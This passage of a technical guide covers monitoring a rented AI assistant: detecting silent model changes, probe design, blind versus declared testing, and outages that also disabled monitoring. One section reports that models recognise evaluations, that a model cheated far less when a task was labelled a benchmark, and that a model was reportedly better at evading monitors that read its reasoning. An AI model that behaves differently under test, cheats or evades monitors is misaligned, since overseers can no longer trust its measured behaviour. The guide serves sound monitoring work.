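| Ordinary prompt (gap 2) | 1 | 88.1% | 88.3% |
| Ordinary prompt (gap 2) | 0.01 | 100% | 100% |

Only the border input at low temperature shows a large effect. Let *δ* be the change in the gap. The change in *p*, divided by the noise of one reply, is then about (*δ*/*T*)√(*p*(1 − *p*)). This is the formula for hard cases in a graded set, with *δ*/*T* in place of *δ*. For an exact tie, the square root is one half at every temperature, so the ratio grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. For an ordinary prompt, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks much faster than 1/*T* grows, so the ratio falls to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the same result for a full vocabulary and almost any small change in the weights.

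Even at temperature zero, a border input, where the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, can produce either token, because rounding differs between requests and can put either one ahead. Once an update changes the gap between the scores by more than rounding does, the model returns the same token every time.

The program finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one output. It then records 50 replies to each of five border inputs as the reference. Each later check sends the five prompts three times, 15 requests in all, and measures how far the mix of tokens has moved from the reference. One prompt would not be enough because, even if nothing has changed, three replies to an evenly balanced border input all match a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening for all five is one in 1,024.

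In tests based on TinyChange, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next best text-only method, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same cost and needed $67 to reach 0.88. B3IT performed nearly as well as log probability tracking without needing log probabilities.

Border inputs were common because computers round the scores, creating exact ties that should almost never occur in theory. The researchers found border inputs at 73% of 131 commercial endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts, and at 78% after trying more prompts and allowing some models to reason before answering. They also checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, a hosting company, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. None of the 37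 suspected changes in the earlier study had such strong confirmation, though a complete replacement is the easiest kind of change to detect.

B3IT depends on a low temperature, a setting that some models ignore. It also fails when a service hides the model's reasoning, because the first token is then hidden. After each change, the program may have to search for border inputs again, because one model's border inputs are almost unrelated to another's. In the field study, the search cost only about half a cent per endpoint.

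### Fixed fingerprints and relay audits

Prompts chosen for one model make it hard to compare several models. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same prompts for every endpoint and keeps them after a change. Its program, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests for each fingerprint and converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then compares fingerprints by energy distance, which is twice the average distance between replies from different fingerprints, minus the average distance within each. A permutation test gives a p-value. The program combines the p-values over time with a method related to testing by betting, so that frequent checks don't multiply false alarms.

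In trials on a locally hosted model, the next hourly fingerprint was enough to detect a switch of model family, a new version, different serving software or compressed weights. Detecting a drop in sampling temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 fingerprints. Live monitoring raised an alert in December 2025, and the hosting company Parasail confirmed that it coincided with a move to another hardware supplier after a machine failed.

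Leshin and colleagues also used the fixed prompts to compare companies hosting the same model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra triggered a change alert, while the endpoint run by the model's creator, Moonshot, triggered none. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests across machines with different configurations, so that each fingerprint came from a different mix of machines. It seems unlikely that the company was updating the model every few hours. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't always distinguish a change from constant instability.

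A customer who buys access through a reseller, or relay, may also want to know which model is answering. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) prompt models to choose from short lists of items such as letters, numbers or colours. Different models tend to pick different items, even when told to choose at random. The researchers put five such questions to the relay 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source, usually the model owner's service. They run a standard chi-squared test on each question and combine the five p-values, giving the most weight to the smallest.

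The team tested the audit on all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. It clearly separated the substitutes from the genuine models, even when both came from the same company. In simulations, it identified the right substitute 99.9% of the time with only ten answers per question.

The audit can also estimate what share of requests went to the substitute. Suppose the genuine model picks 7 in 60% of its answers, the substitute picks it in 20%, and the relay picks it in 50%. If a share *π* of requests goes to the substitute, then 0.6(1 − *π*) + 0.2*π* = 0.5, so *π* is 25%. The audit fits *π* to all answers at once and tries each candidate substitute. In simulations where half the requests went to the substitute, the estimate's typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200.

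A failed audit doesn't prove that the relay has swapped the model. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its instructions or settings. An instruction to answer in lower case or in a set format made DeepSeek Flash fail at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69% of audits under the mildest changes.

| Method | What it needs | Requests per check | Reported cost | What it can tell apart |
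|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Text, and published weights or an earlier sample | 250, up to 50 tokens each in the main trials | Under $1 per audit | Altered and unaltered models |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | About 10, one token each | $0.14 a year at one request an hour | Changed and unchanged endpoints, including very small changes |
| B3IT | Text and a low temperature | 15, one token each | $2.20 a year at one check an hour | Changed and unchanged endpoints, including very small changes |
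| Stability Monitor | Text | 800, a few tokens each | Not reported | Changes over time, and differences between hosts |
| Relay audit | Text and a trusted source for each model | 250 short choices | $0.003 to $0.048 per audit | Which model is answering, and for what share of requests |

At those prices, an hourly relay audit would cost between about $26 and $420 a year. That is more than B3IT costs, so the audit makes more sense as a follow-up after a cheaper test has found a change. Similar comparisons can also cover a model's actions. *AgentProv* (2026) compares how often a model chooses each available tool. The insurer could use this to check whether its rented model still looks up the customer's record when asked about a renewal date.

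### Why a change may do no harm

None of these tests can show whether an update made the answers better or worse. For example, in the 2023 ChatGPT study, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to solve 50 programming problems and submitted its replies directly to an automatic judge. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, because the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the extra text removed, the share of correct programs rose from 52% in March to 70% in June.

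That update improved the answers for customers who read the code on a screen but harmed companies that ran the replies automatically, because most replies stopped working. The insurer's website also reads replies automatically, so a change in format could break it even if every stated excess remained correct.

The same study's best-known result is harder to interpret. GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the first version of the study, pointed out that all 500 test numbers were prime. It added 500 non-prime numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime". It concluded that the model's behaviour had changed without a change in its ability.

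The revised study uses equal numbers of primes and composites, so a model that always guessed "prime" would score only 50%, well below the March version's 84.0%. The revised study and the response probably disagree because they tested different numbers. The response left out any number with a factor below 30, whereas the revised study drew numbers at random, and many were even or ended in 5. The March version could recognise these easy cases, so the June version did lose some ability, though less than the headline figures suggest.

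The size of a change is also a poor guide to the harm it does. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between models on programming problems (*R*² = 0.392). Some pairs of models were equally inaccurate but far apart, because they failed in different ways.

The opposite error, missing a real fault, is more dangerous for the insurer. The document search could start returning last year's policy edition, with its £100 excess for water damage, while the rented model stays the same. The model's log probabilities for "x" would not change, its border inputs would still produce two tokens, and every test of the bare model would pass. Abraham and Bucknall use the term "system-layer changes" for changes to retrieval, instructions and routing, and distinguish them from changes to the model's weights.

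The insurer could instead run a two-sample test on the whole assistant's replies to the burst-pipe question. If the test compares the sum stated in each reply, it would detect a switch from £350 to £100 within a few replies. But it would also raise an alarm when the test customer's excess correctly rises to £400 on 17 March, and only an answer key can distinguish the error from the correct change. The test would also miss an error that was already present when the insurer recorded the reference replies, because the new replies would contain the same error.

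### Using a change test to trigger a graded run

A small change test is therefore most useful for deciding when to run a larger graded one. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log probability tracking for this purpose, with frequent checks and a fuller investigation after each alarm. The insurer could run B3IT on its rented model every hour and, when B3IT detects a change, send a full set of graded cases through the whole assistant. Collecting 1,060 answers one after another, at two seconds each, would take about 35 minutes instead of nearly four days.

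The saving can be large. At a penny per graded answer, a run of 1,060 answers costs £10.60, so an insurer that runs it daily would spend about £3,900 a year. A dozen triggered runs would cost about £127.

An hourly test at the 5% level would produce about 438 false alarms a year, compared with about nine at the 0.1% level, so the trigger threshold needs some care. A false alarm here only starts an unnecessary graded run, so the insurer can accept more of them than if each one called an engineer.

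A change in the model should not be the only trigger. Abraham and Bucknall propose that companies reassess a system after a change in its capabilities, a drift in its behaviour or a change to one of its components. The insurer knows when it edits a policy document, rewrites the assistant's instructions or releases new code, so it can start a graded run each time. It should also keep the ordinary probe running every five minutes, since a search index can fail without anyone editing anything. Together, the two kinds of test also help to locate a fault:

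| Change test on the bare model | Graded cases through the whole assistant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Steady | No detectable fault |
| No change | Worse | A fault in the documents, the search or the insurer's code |
| Change | Steady | A model update with no measurable harm |
| Change | Worse | A harmful model update, unless something else changed at the same time |

After a harmless update, the insurer has to record a new reference for the change test and, if it uses B3IT, find new border inputs. It also has to remeasure the error rates of any language model that grades the replies.

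A trigger doesn't make the graded run more sensitive. With 1,060 answers, the insurer would still usually miss a fall from 95% to 94%. But the change test gives an approximate date for the update, so the insurer can compare all its graded answers from before that date with all those after it. Without the date, it would have to guess where to divide the record, and a wrong guess would mix answers from both versions and make the fall look smaller.

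## When the system can tell a probe from a user

The pass rates and detection times so far assume that the assistant treats a probe like a customer's question. If it doesn't, more probes won't help. For example, if customers get wrong answers 15% of the time but the test customer gets them only 2% of the time, ten thousand probes would estimate the 2% rate precisely without detecting the 15% rate. This gap can arise accidentally from ordinary features of the insurer's software, or because someone wants the test to go well.

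### Caches, test accounts and known cases

To save money, the insurer's website might use a cache, a store of recent replies that it reuses when the same question comes in again. Suppose the cache keeps each reply for 24 hours. The probe sends its burst-pipe question every ten minutes, so the model answers it once a day and the cache supplies the other 143 replies. If the model breaks just after giving a correct answer, the probe keeps passing for almost a day. Customers get the broken model's answers during that time, because they word their questions differently and rarely match a stored one. Some caches restart the 24 hours whenever they reuse a reply. Such a cache would never drop the burst-pipe answer, because the probe asks for it every ten minutes.

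A cache can also cause false alarms. The healthy assistant fails this case 2% of the time by chance, and if the cache stores one of those failures, the next 143 runs fail too. Cached replies are usually easy to spot because they arrive in a few milliseconds instead of two seconds. Model owners' "prompt caching" is different because it only saves the work of processing a repeated prompt, and the model still writes each reply afresh.

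Test accounts cause a second kind of accident. Many companies give new software to their staff and test accounts first. If the insurer does so, its test customer may be using code that other customers won't get until next week, and the probe will pass as soon as engineers fix a fault that those customers still have. Starting a new session doesn't help, because the routing depends on the account. Security filters can cause the opposite error by blocking the probe as an unwanted robot while customers get through. Exempting the probe's network address prevents this, but the probe then no longer tests the filter that customers have to pass.

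Engineers can also tune the assistant to the cases they know. An engineer who sees the burst-pipe case fail might add "The excess for burst pipes is £350" to the assistant's instructions. The case passes again, but the document search still returns last year's edition, so a customer with a leaking washing machine still gets the wrong figure. Customers whose policies set a different excess for burst pipes now get a wrong figure too. The engineer may believe the fault is gone. The insurer can catch this by keeping some cases hidden from its developers. If the known cases return to 98% after a repair while hidden cases on the same topic stay at 85%, the repair probably works only for the known cases.

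### Volkswagen's emissions software

The best-known deliberate case is Volkswagen's. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting almost half a million diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. The cars ran their full pollution controls during the test, but on the road they cut those controls back and emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted the deception and said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

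In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Repeating the official test would never have exposed it. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, although both had met it in the laboratory. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the instruments were probably not at fault.

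Volkswagen had a strong motive to cheat, because it couldn't sell the cars without passing emissions tests. The insurer's engineers might have a weaker one if their bonuses depended on the probe's pass rate. The owner of the rented model normally doesn't know the probe exists. A reseller that expects an identity audit has more reason to treat suspicious requests with care.

### Declared and blind samples in laboratories

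Special treatment can also be much milder than fraud. Medical laboratories regularly take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends them samples whose contents the organiser already knows. The laboratory is told which samples these are in a declared test, while in a blind test they look like ordinary patients' samples.

*Evaluation of Blood Lead Proficiency Testing* (Parsons, Reilly and colleagues, 2001) compared declared tests with blind ones. Up to 42 certified laboratories received portions of up to 72 batches of blood, both as declared test samples and disguised as routine patient specimens. A result was unacceptable if it missed the target by more than 4 micrograms per decilitre or 10%, whichever was greater. Of the declared results, 4.5% were unacceptable, compared with 17.7% of the blind ones.

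In the first phase, 13 of 22 laboratories did significantly worse on the blind samples. Seven of the 22 would have passed the programme on their declared samples but failed on their blind ones. Parsons and colleagues conclude that about 60% of laboratories make special efforts on declared samples, but that most of the differences are too small to matter clinically.

Doing better on known tests may take little extra effort. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* explains that a laboratory may measure a declared sample several times and report the average, but measure an ordinary sample only once. Averaging two measurements divides random error by √2. If the blood-lead errors were purely random and followed a bell curve, this alone would cut a 17.7% failure rate to about 6%, most of the way to 4.5%. An AI service could similarly spend more computing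 time on requests it knew to be tests.

EPA's *National Lead Laboratory Accreditation Program* (2001) describes a smaller study of lead in dust and paint. Over three rounds, twelve of the laboratories' clients hid test samples among the samples they normally sent. Every laboratory had recently passed a declared round with samples from the same batches as the hidden ones, but 29 of the hidden results, about 11%, fell outside that round's limits.

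This evidence is weaker than the blood-lead study's. The declared round included only one sample of each of three types per laboratory, or about 30 results. If each had an 11% chance of failing, all 30 would still pass about 3% of the time. The true chance of all 30 passing is higher, because the failures in the blind tests came from a few laboratories, at most four for any one type of sample. Blind testing was also hard to organise. Many clients were small firms, and EPA had to pay for their analyses to get them to take part.

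People can recognize an unannounced test if the sample looks unusual. *Blind testing in firearms* points out that declared tests in forensic laboratories differ from casework in their packaging and paperwork. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center set up blind tests in six of its sections. The center first studied how real evidence reached each section so that its invented cases would look the same.

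### Whether models recognise tests

The model itself might notice that it is being tested and respond differently. Researchers call this noticing evaluation awareness. One way to measure it is to show a model records of conversations and ask which were tests. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 records from 61 sources. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which builds on their method, the best of nine models reached an AUC of 0.83, where guessing would give 0.5. For records of agents carrying out tasks with tools, the figure reached 0.95. *EvalDetectBench* also found that these scores change with the wording of the question and with which model wrote the records.

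Counting how often models mention being tested gives a different picture. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus:

| Model | Identified a test when asked afterwards | Mentioned being tested without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

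Anyone who counted only the spontaneous remarks would have concluded that awareness was falling. Evidence from inside models also suggests that a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognized one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of six models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer.

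The newest models appear to be more aware of being evaluated. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document, on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the card's main findings include that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz expects future versions always to be aware of evaluations unless OpenAI changes course, though an increase between two models is weak evidence that this will always be so.

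Recognising a test matters to the insurer only if it changes the system's answer. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a small experiment in which it did, using a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding one sentence that described the task as part of a benchmark cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

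Most of these findings apply only loosely to a short, routine probe. The models scored highest on long agent tasks, which contain many details that may seem artificial. A customer might well type the burst-pipe question. If the account and conversation history also look ordinary, the model has no evidence to distinguish the probe from a real user's question.

A system that detects a probe also can't hide most of the faults that worry the insurer. If the document search returns last year's policy, the model will report the old excess however carefully it answers. If the model is short of computing power or its owner has compressed its weights, detecting a test won't restore the lost ability.

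The refusal cases are more exposed to this problem because a request for a neighbour's excess resembles a safety test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites research in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. The 720 consecutive refusals, which put the failure rate below 0.42%, may therefore overstate how well the assistant protects real neighbours. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

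### Making a probe look ordinary

The insurer can remove most of the differences by giving its probes ordinary accounts. The assistant's code may pass the customer's record to the model with the question, so a customer called "Test User 7" who pays no premium would stand out. The insurer also needs many accounts, because at 288 probes a day, even 50 test customers would each ask nearly six questions a day, far more than real customers do. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, starting a new session won't clear that history, so the insurer has to retire accounts from time to time. Each account needs a plausible address and a policy, and someone has to keep it up to date.

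Irregular timing also helps. Suppose rebuilding the search index breaks the assistant from two to four minutes past every hour. A probe that runs at exactly :00, :05, :10 and so on will always miss the fault. If the program instead picks a random moment within each five-minute slot, it has a 40% chance of hitting the fault each hour and a 95% chance within six hours. The number of probes stays the same, but the gap between consecutive probes can grow to almost ten minutes, so a total breakdown may take a little longer to confirm.

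Varying the question itself takes more work. A template is a question with blanks that the program fills in differently each time, along with a rule for the expected answer. For the burst pipe, it might be "I'm on policy [number]. A pipe burst in my [room] [time]. How much of the claim do I pay myself?" The insurer sets up four test policies, each belonging to a different test customer, and an employee reads the excesses from the policy documents:

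| Policy number | General excess | Expected answer (water damage) |
|---|---|---|
| HP-204718 | £100 | £350 |
| HP-330965 | £200 | £450 |
| HP-517302 | £250 | £500 |
| HP-846120 | £150 | £275 |

For each run, the program picks a row, logs in as that customer, puts the policy number in the question and requires the answer to contain the sum from the same row. If the program drew the policy number and the sum separately, a healthy assistant would fail three runs out of four.

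An engineer's patch that always answers £350 would pass the original case every time but only a quarter of the template's runs, so its chance of passing ten in a row is about one in a million. The template can also expose a cache that matches similar questions instead of identical ones. Such a cache might give the customer with policy HP-517302 the £350 it had stored for HP-204718, and real customers would be getting one another's figures too.

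To get past a cache that matches identical questions, the program needs enough versions that none repeats before its cached reply expires. Four policies, five rooms, three times ("last night", "this morning", "yesterday") and three wordings of the final question give 180 versions. If the program sends them in a fixed order, one every ten minutes, each repeats after 30 hours, by which time a 24-hour cache has dropped the old reply. If many customers receive cached replies, the insurer should also keep a fixed question to test those replies.

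Using multiple versions of a probe makes the baseline slower to collect. Collecting 200 healthy runs of every version would take 250 days. Grouping the versions by policy cuts that to under six days, but assumes that the room and the wording make little difference to the pass rate. An employee also has to check that no substitution changes the right answer. For instance, a garage might count as an outbuilding with its own excess.

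Templates still reflect how an employee imagines customers talk. Cases modelled on real requests, including their spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, are closer to how customers write. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write its own final reply. OpenAI warns that traffic changes over time and that the original conditions are hard to reconstruct.

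The insurer should ask customers for permission before using their messages as probes. It should then rewrite each message around a test customer, because details other than the name, such as a flood in "the flat above the bakery" on a given date, could identify someone. Customers who agree may differ from those who refuse, and an employee still has to look up the right answer to each message.

A simple way to check whether the probes pass as real messages is to mix 50 of them with 50 real user messages, used with consent, and ask an employee who hasn't seen any of them to sort the two. Guessing gives about 50 correct, with a standard deviation of five, so a score above 60 suggests that the probes stand out. A lower score is only partly reassuring, since a model may detect patterns that a person misses.

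### Whether to label probes

The more a probe looks like an ordinary customer question, the more it can distort the insurer's usage statistics. Suppose 30 customers a day ask about burst pipes. With 144 unlabelled probes on the same subject, the statistics would show 174 such questions, and the product department might conclude that burst pipes were much more common than they are. A label on each probe, such as a marker in the request, would let the insurer's software exclude it from the statistics.

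But any software that can read the label can also act on it. An engineer with no intention of cheating might send labelled requests to spare machines to keep the main ones free for customers. If the label reaches the model, it may also change the model's behaviour, as happened with Fable 5.2.

One compromise is to identify the probes only after they have run. The probe program keeps a private list of its conversation numbers and gives it to the data team the next morning, and the team removes those conversations from the statistics. Nobody can treat a probe differently while it is running, because nothing in the request marks it. The statistics are provisional for a day, which is usually harmless. Any probe that triggers immediate action, such as a claim that sends out a plumber, still belongs in a test environment, because the list would arrive too late to stop it.

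The list names the test accounts, so anyone who reads it can recognise tomorrow's probes. The insurer can restrict it to one or two people, or have the program release only totals. The data team can still subtract the 144 probes from the day's count of burst-pipe questions without knowing which ones they were. If an outside auditor runs the probe, the insurer may want proof that the auditor didn't choose the list after seeing the replies. The auditor can write the day's questions and times in advance and give the insurer a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the list. When the auditor later reveals the list, the insurer recalculates the code, which will differ if the list has been changed.

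Another compromise is to label nine probes in ten and compare their failure rate with that of the rest, much as Parsons and colleagues compared declared and blind blood samples. If the rates differed as much as they did for those samples, at 4.5% and 17.7%, about 70 unlabelled probes would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 29 a day, that would take less than three days. Detecting a difference between 5% and 8% would take about 690 unlabelled probes, or 24 days. The insurer can tell its engineers that unlabelled probes exist without saying which they are. Parsons and colleagues suggest that even occasional blind testing may discourage laboratories from taking extra care over test samples, and engineers may respond similarly.

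## Where the probe runs and how its alarm gets out

Even a probe that looks exactly like a customer can't report an outage if it stops whenever the assistant does. If the insurer runs the probe on a spare server in the assistant's own data centre, a power cut could stop both. The engineer on duty would then get no message, because no probe would be running to detect the failure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables two supposedly separate components together.

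### What a probe can share with its target

A shared component can cause a miss, where the probe passes while customers have a problem; a false alarm, where the probe reports a fault the assistant doesn't have; or silence, where no result or alert arrives. Most components can cause more than one of these, so the table gives the most likely one.

| Shared component | What can go wrong | Usual result |
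|---|---|---|
| Cloud region, a group of data centres in one area | A network failure stops the assistant and the probe | Silence |
| Domain name service (DNS), which turns web names into numerical addresses | The probe can't reach the assistant, and can't look up the paging service to report it | Silence |
| Content delivery network, which carries traffic between users and websites | The network fails, and the service that receives the alerts sits behind it too | Silence |
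| Login service | New logins fail, so every probe fails, while customers already logged in get correct answers | False alarm about the answers |
| Client library, the code that reads data from another system | One bug misreads excesses for both the assistant and the answer key | Miss |
| Configuration store, which holds settings | A bad edit points both the document search and the answer key to last year's policies | Miss |
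| Model provider | The model that grades the replies goes down with the model that writes them | Silence |
| Alert channel | The insurer's email fails along with its website | Silence |
| Staff | An engineer breaks the assistant, then "corrects" the reference case to match | Miss |

If the probe stops reporting, a second program can detect this by watching for the missing signal. A fault that the probe misses is harder to deal with, because the record looks the same as it would on a day with no faults.

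The insurer's probe has to share part of the customers' route, since it can only test the public address and the customer login by using them. But only the request needs to take that route. The parts that schedule the probe, store the expected answers, grade the replies and send the alerts should depend on it as little as possible.

### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how much common causes matter. Suppose the assistant and the probe are each down 1% of the time (*Q* = 0.01). If their failures were independent, both would be down at the same time *Q*², or 0.01%, of the time, about 53 minutes a year.

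The model assumes that a fraction *β* of each component's failures come from events that take down both. The remaining failures are independent, so the share of time when both are down is

*βQ* + [(1 − *β*)*Q*]².

If a tenth of failures are common to both the probe and the assistant, the probability that both are down is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.00108, or about 0.11%. That is about eleven times the probability under independence, and amounts to nine and a half hours a year. The probe is then down during about one in nine of the assistant's failures, instead of one in 100.

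Making the probe itself more reliable barely helps. If the insurer cut the probe's independent failures by 90%, both systems would still be down together 0.10% of the time. Moving the probe somewhere that shares less with the assistant, so that *β* falls to 0.01, would reduce that to 0.02%.

The model assumes that both components fail equally often, that every common event takes down both completely and for the same length of time, and that nothing else links their failures. These assumptions are more reasonable for two identical pumps than for an assistant and a probe. The model also treats each component as either up or down, so it leaves out misses, during which both appear to work.

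*β* is also hard to measure. If the probe was down during two of the assistant's last 20 outages, the best estimate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%.

### Outages that also disabled the monitoring

Operators' reports describe several failures of this kind. On 28 February 2017, an employee of Amazon Web Services (AWS) entered a command incorrectly and removed too many servers from S3, a storage service that many websites use. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the outage began at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time. Staff couldn't update the status of individual services on the public dashboard until 11:37, because the tool for editing it depended on S3. Until then, they posted updates on Twitter and in a banner on the dashboard. AWS has since changed the tool to run in several regions, so it no longer depends on a single region, though it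 still depends on AWS.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022). Facebook (2021) explains that a maintenance command meant to assess network capacity disconnected all of its data centres. A tool that should have blocked the command had a bug.

Facebook had set up its DNS servers to withdraw from the internet whenever they couldn't reach the data centres, since that normally meant a bad local connection. This time they all withdrew at once, and nobody outside could find Facebook's servers. The loss of DNS also broke many of the engineers' tools for investigating outages. Their out-of-band network, a separate connection for reaching equipment in an emergency, was down too. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them further.

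A Google Cloud outage on 12 June 2025 is closer to the insurer's situation. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a notice from a company whose checkout service had trouble that day, reproduces Google's report. A policy update containing blank fields crashed the software that authorises requests, in every region. Google posted its first notice about an hour later because the outage had also taken down its status page. Some customers' own monitoring ran on Google Cloud and also failed, "leaving them without a signal of the incident". Ventrata posted its own notice 42 minutes after the crashes began, about 20 minutes before it recorded Google's acknowledgement.

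An outage at Cloudflare, which runs a content delivery network, affected OpenAI and Anthropic on 18 November 2025, according to the network-monitoring service ThousandEyes. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), the company's own account, attributes the outage to a change in database permissions that doubled the size of a file Cloudflare uses to recognise automated traffic. The file then exceeded a fixed limit and crashed the software that routes requests.

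An automated test found the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic. Most traffic didn't recover until 14:30, partly because the network kept recovering and failing again. A program regenerated the file every five minutes, and at first only some of the database servers produced the bad version. Staff suspected an attack, and their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely outside its own network, happened to go down at the same time.

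Some of Cloudflare's customers had a different fault that a probe could easily have missed. Their websites returned no errors, but Cloudflare's older software gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so sites that block suspected bots turned away real people. If the insurer had been one of those customers and had exempted its probe from the bot filter, the probe would have kept passing while the site blocked policyholders.

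A public outage tracker is not a dependable backup either. ThousandEyes lists Downdetector, which collects users' reports of problems, among the services that the S3 outage disrupted. TechBriefly (2025) reports that Downdetector's pages wouldn't load during the 2025 Cloudflare outage because the site used Cloudflare to keep out bots.

### The overlapping AI outages of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within a few hours. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* puts the first errors at about 13:23 UTC for Claude, 13:30 for Grok and shortly before 15:00 for ChatGPT. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue and OpenAI blamed a routing error. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised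 to its "impacted compute partners".

Anthropic may be one of those partners. It agreed in May to use all the computing capacity at one SpaceXAI site in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists it as a user of another. But Anthropic has not named an outside supplier as the cause, and public information doesn't establish that any of the three outages shared a supplier. OpenAI attributed its outage to a routing error, which doesn't fit the speculation, reported by ITPro, that people leaving Grok and Claude overloaded ChatGPT.

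An insurer that used Claude for its assistant and Grok as a grader or backup would have lost both that morning, even if the timing was a coincidence. Rival suppliers can depend on the same building, and the insurer may have no way to find out.

### A design for the insurer

The insurer starts by renting two small servers from different companies, neither of which hosts the assistant. Each server has its own scheduler, DNS provider and copy of the reference cases. They take turns, each sending a probe every ten minutes, so the assistant receives one every five. If one server stops, the assistant still receives a probe every ten minutes, but a fault affecting 16% of requests would take three hours to detect with 95% probability, instead of 90 minutes.

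Using different companies won't help if both servers install the same faulty update overnight. Datadog's *2023-03-08 Incident* (2023) describes how an automatic operating-system update disrupted Datadog, a monitoring company. More than 90% of its servers ran the affected version. The insurer should therefore update one server, wait at least a day, and then update the other.

Each server sends its results to the insurer's ordinary monitoring system, and sends urgent alerts directly to a paging company that phones the engineer on duty. Google's Cloudprober, for example, can export results to several systems at once. The direct route must not use the insurer's email, network or staff login. The engineer also needs a separate login for the probe's results, and a copy of the emergency instructions and phone numbers that they can open even when the insurer's systems are down.

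The third part is a heartbeat, a regular signal whose absence counts as an alarm. Google Cloud's *Service Health* describes a fault that shows why the insurer needs one. Google's monitoring service failed, so some alerts never went out and others arrived up to two hours late. The service also closed some open incidents because the alerting signal had disappeared, in effect treating the missing signal as a sign of recovery. *Service Health* (2021) reports that a different monitoring fault, in October 2021, may have sent customers false alerts.

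Each of the insurer's servers sends a heartbeat to an outside company after every completed cycle. If 25 minutes pass without one, the company phones the engineer through a different paging service from the one the probes use. The server should send the heartbeat only after it has graded and saved a reply, because a separate timer could keep sending heartbeats after the probe froze. Each heartbeat should also include the number of replies graded, since a program with an empty list of cases would complete every cycle without testing anything.

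The company that checks the heartbeats can fail too. The last check should be a person, because any program added to watch the company could also fail. The company can send a routine text message at nine every morning, and the engineer on duty can investigate if it doesn't come.

The last part is a second target that the insurer knows to be healthy. It is a small web page, hosted with a third company, that returns a stored reply in the assistant's format: "You pay the first £350 of the claim." The probe fetches and grades this reply just as it does the assistant's. If the probe suddenly fails both targets, the fault is probably in the probe. Control answers test only the grader, whereas this target also tests the network connection and the code that reads replies. At set times the page should return "£100" instead, and the probe must fail that reply. Otherwise, a broken grader that passed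 everything would go unnoticed.

The engineer can read the signals together. In this table, A and B are the two servers, and a pass on the known-healthy target means the verdict was as expected.

| Assistant | Known-healthy target | Heartbeats | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B pass | A and B pass | Both arrive | No detectable fault |
| A and B fail | A and B pass | Both arrive | A fault in the assistant, or an error in the answer key |
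| Only A fails | A and B pass | Both arrive | A chance failure, a fault affecting some requests, or a problem on A's route to the assistant |
| Only A fails | Only A fails | Both arrive | A fault in server A |
| A and B fail | A and B fail | Both arrive | A fault in both probes, such as a bad update, or a wide internet failure |
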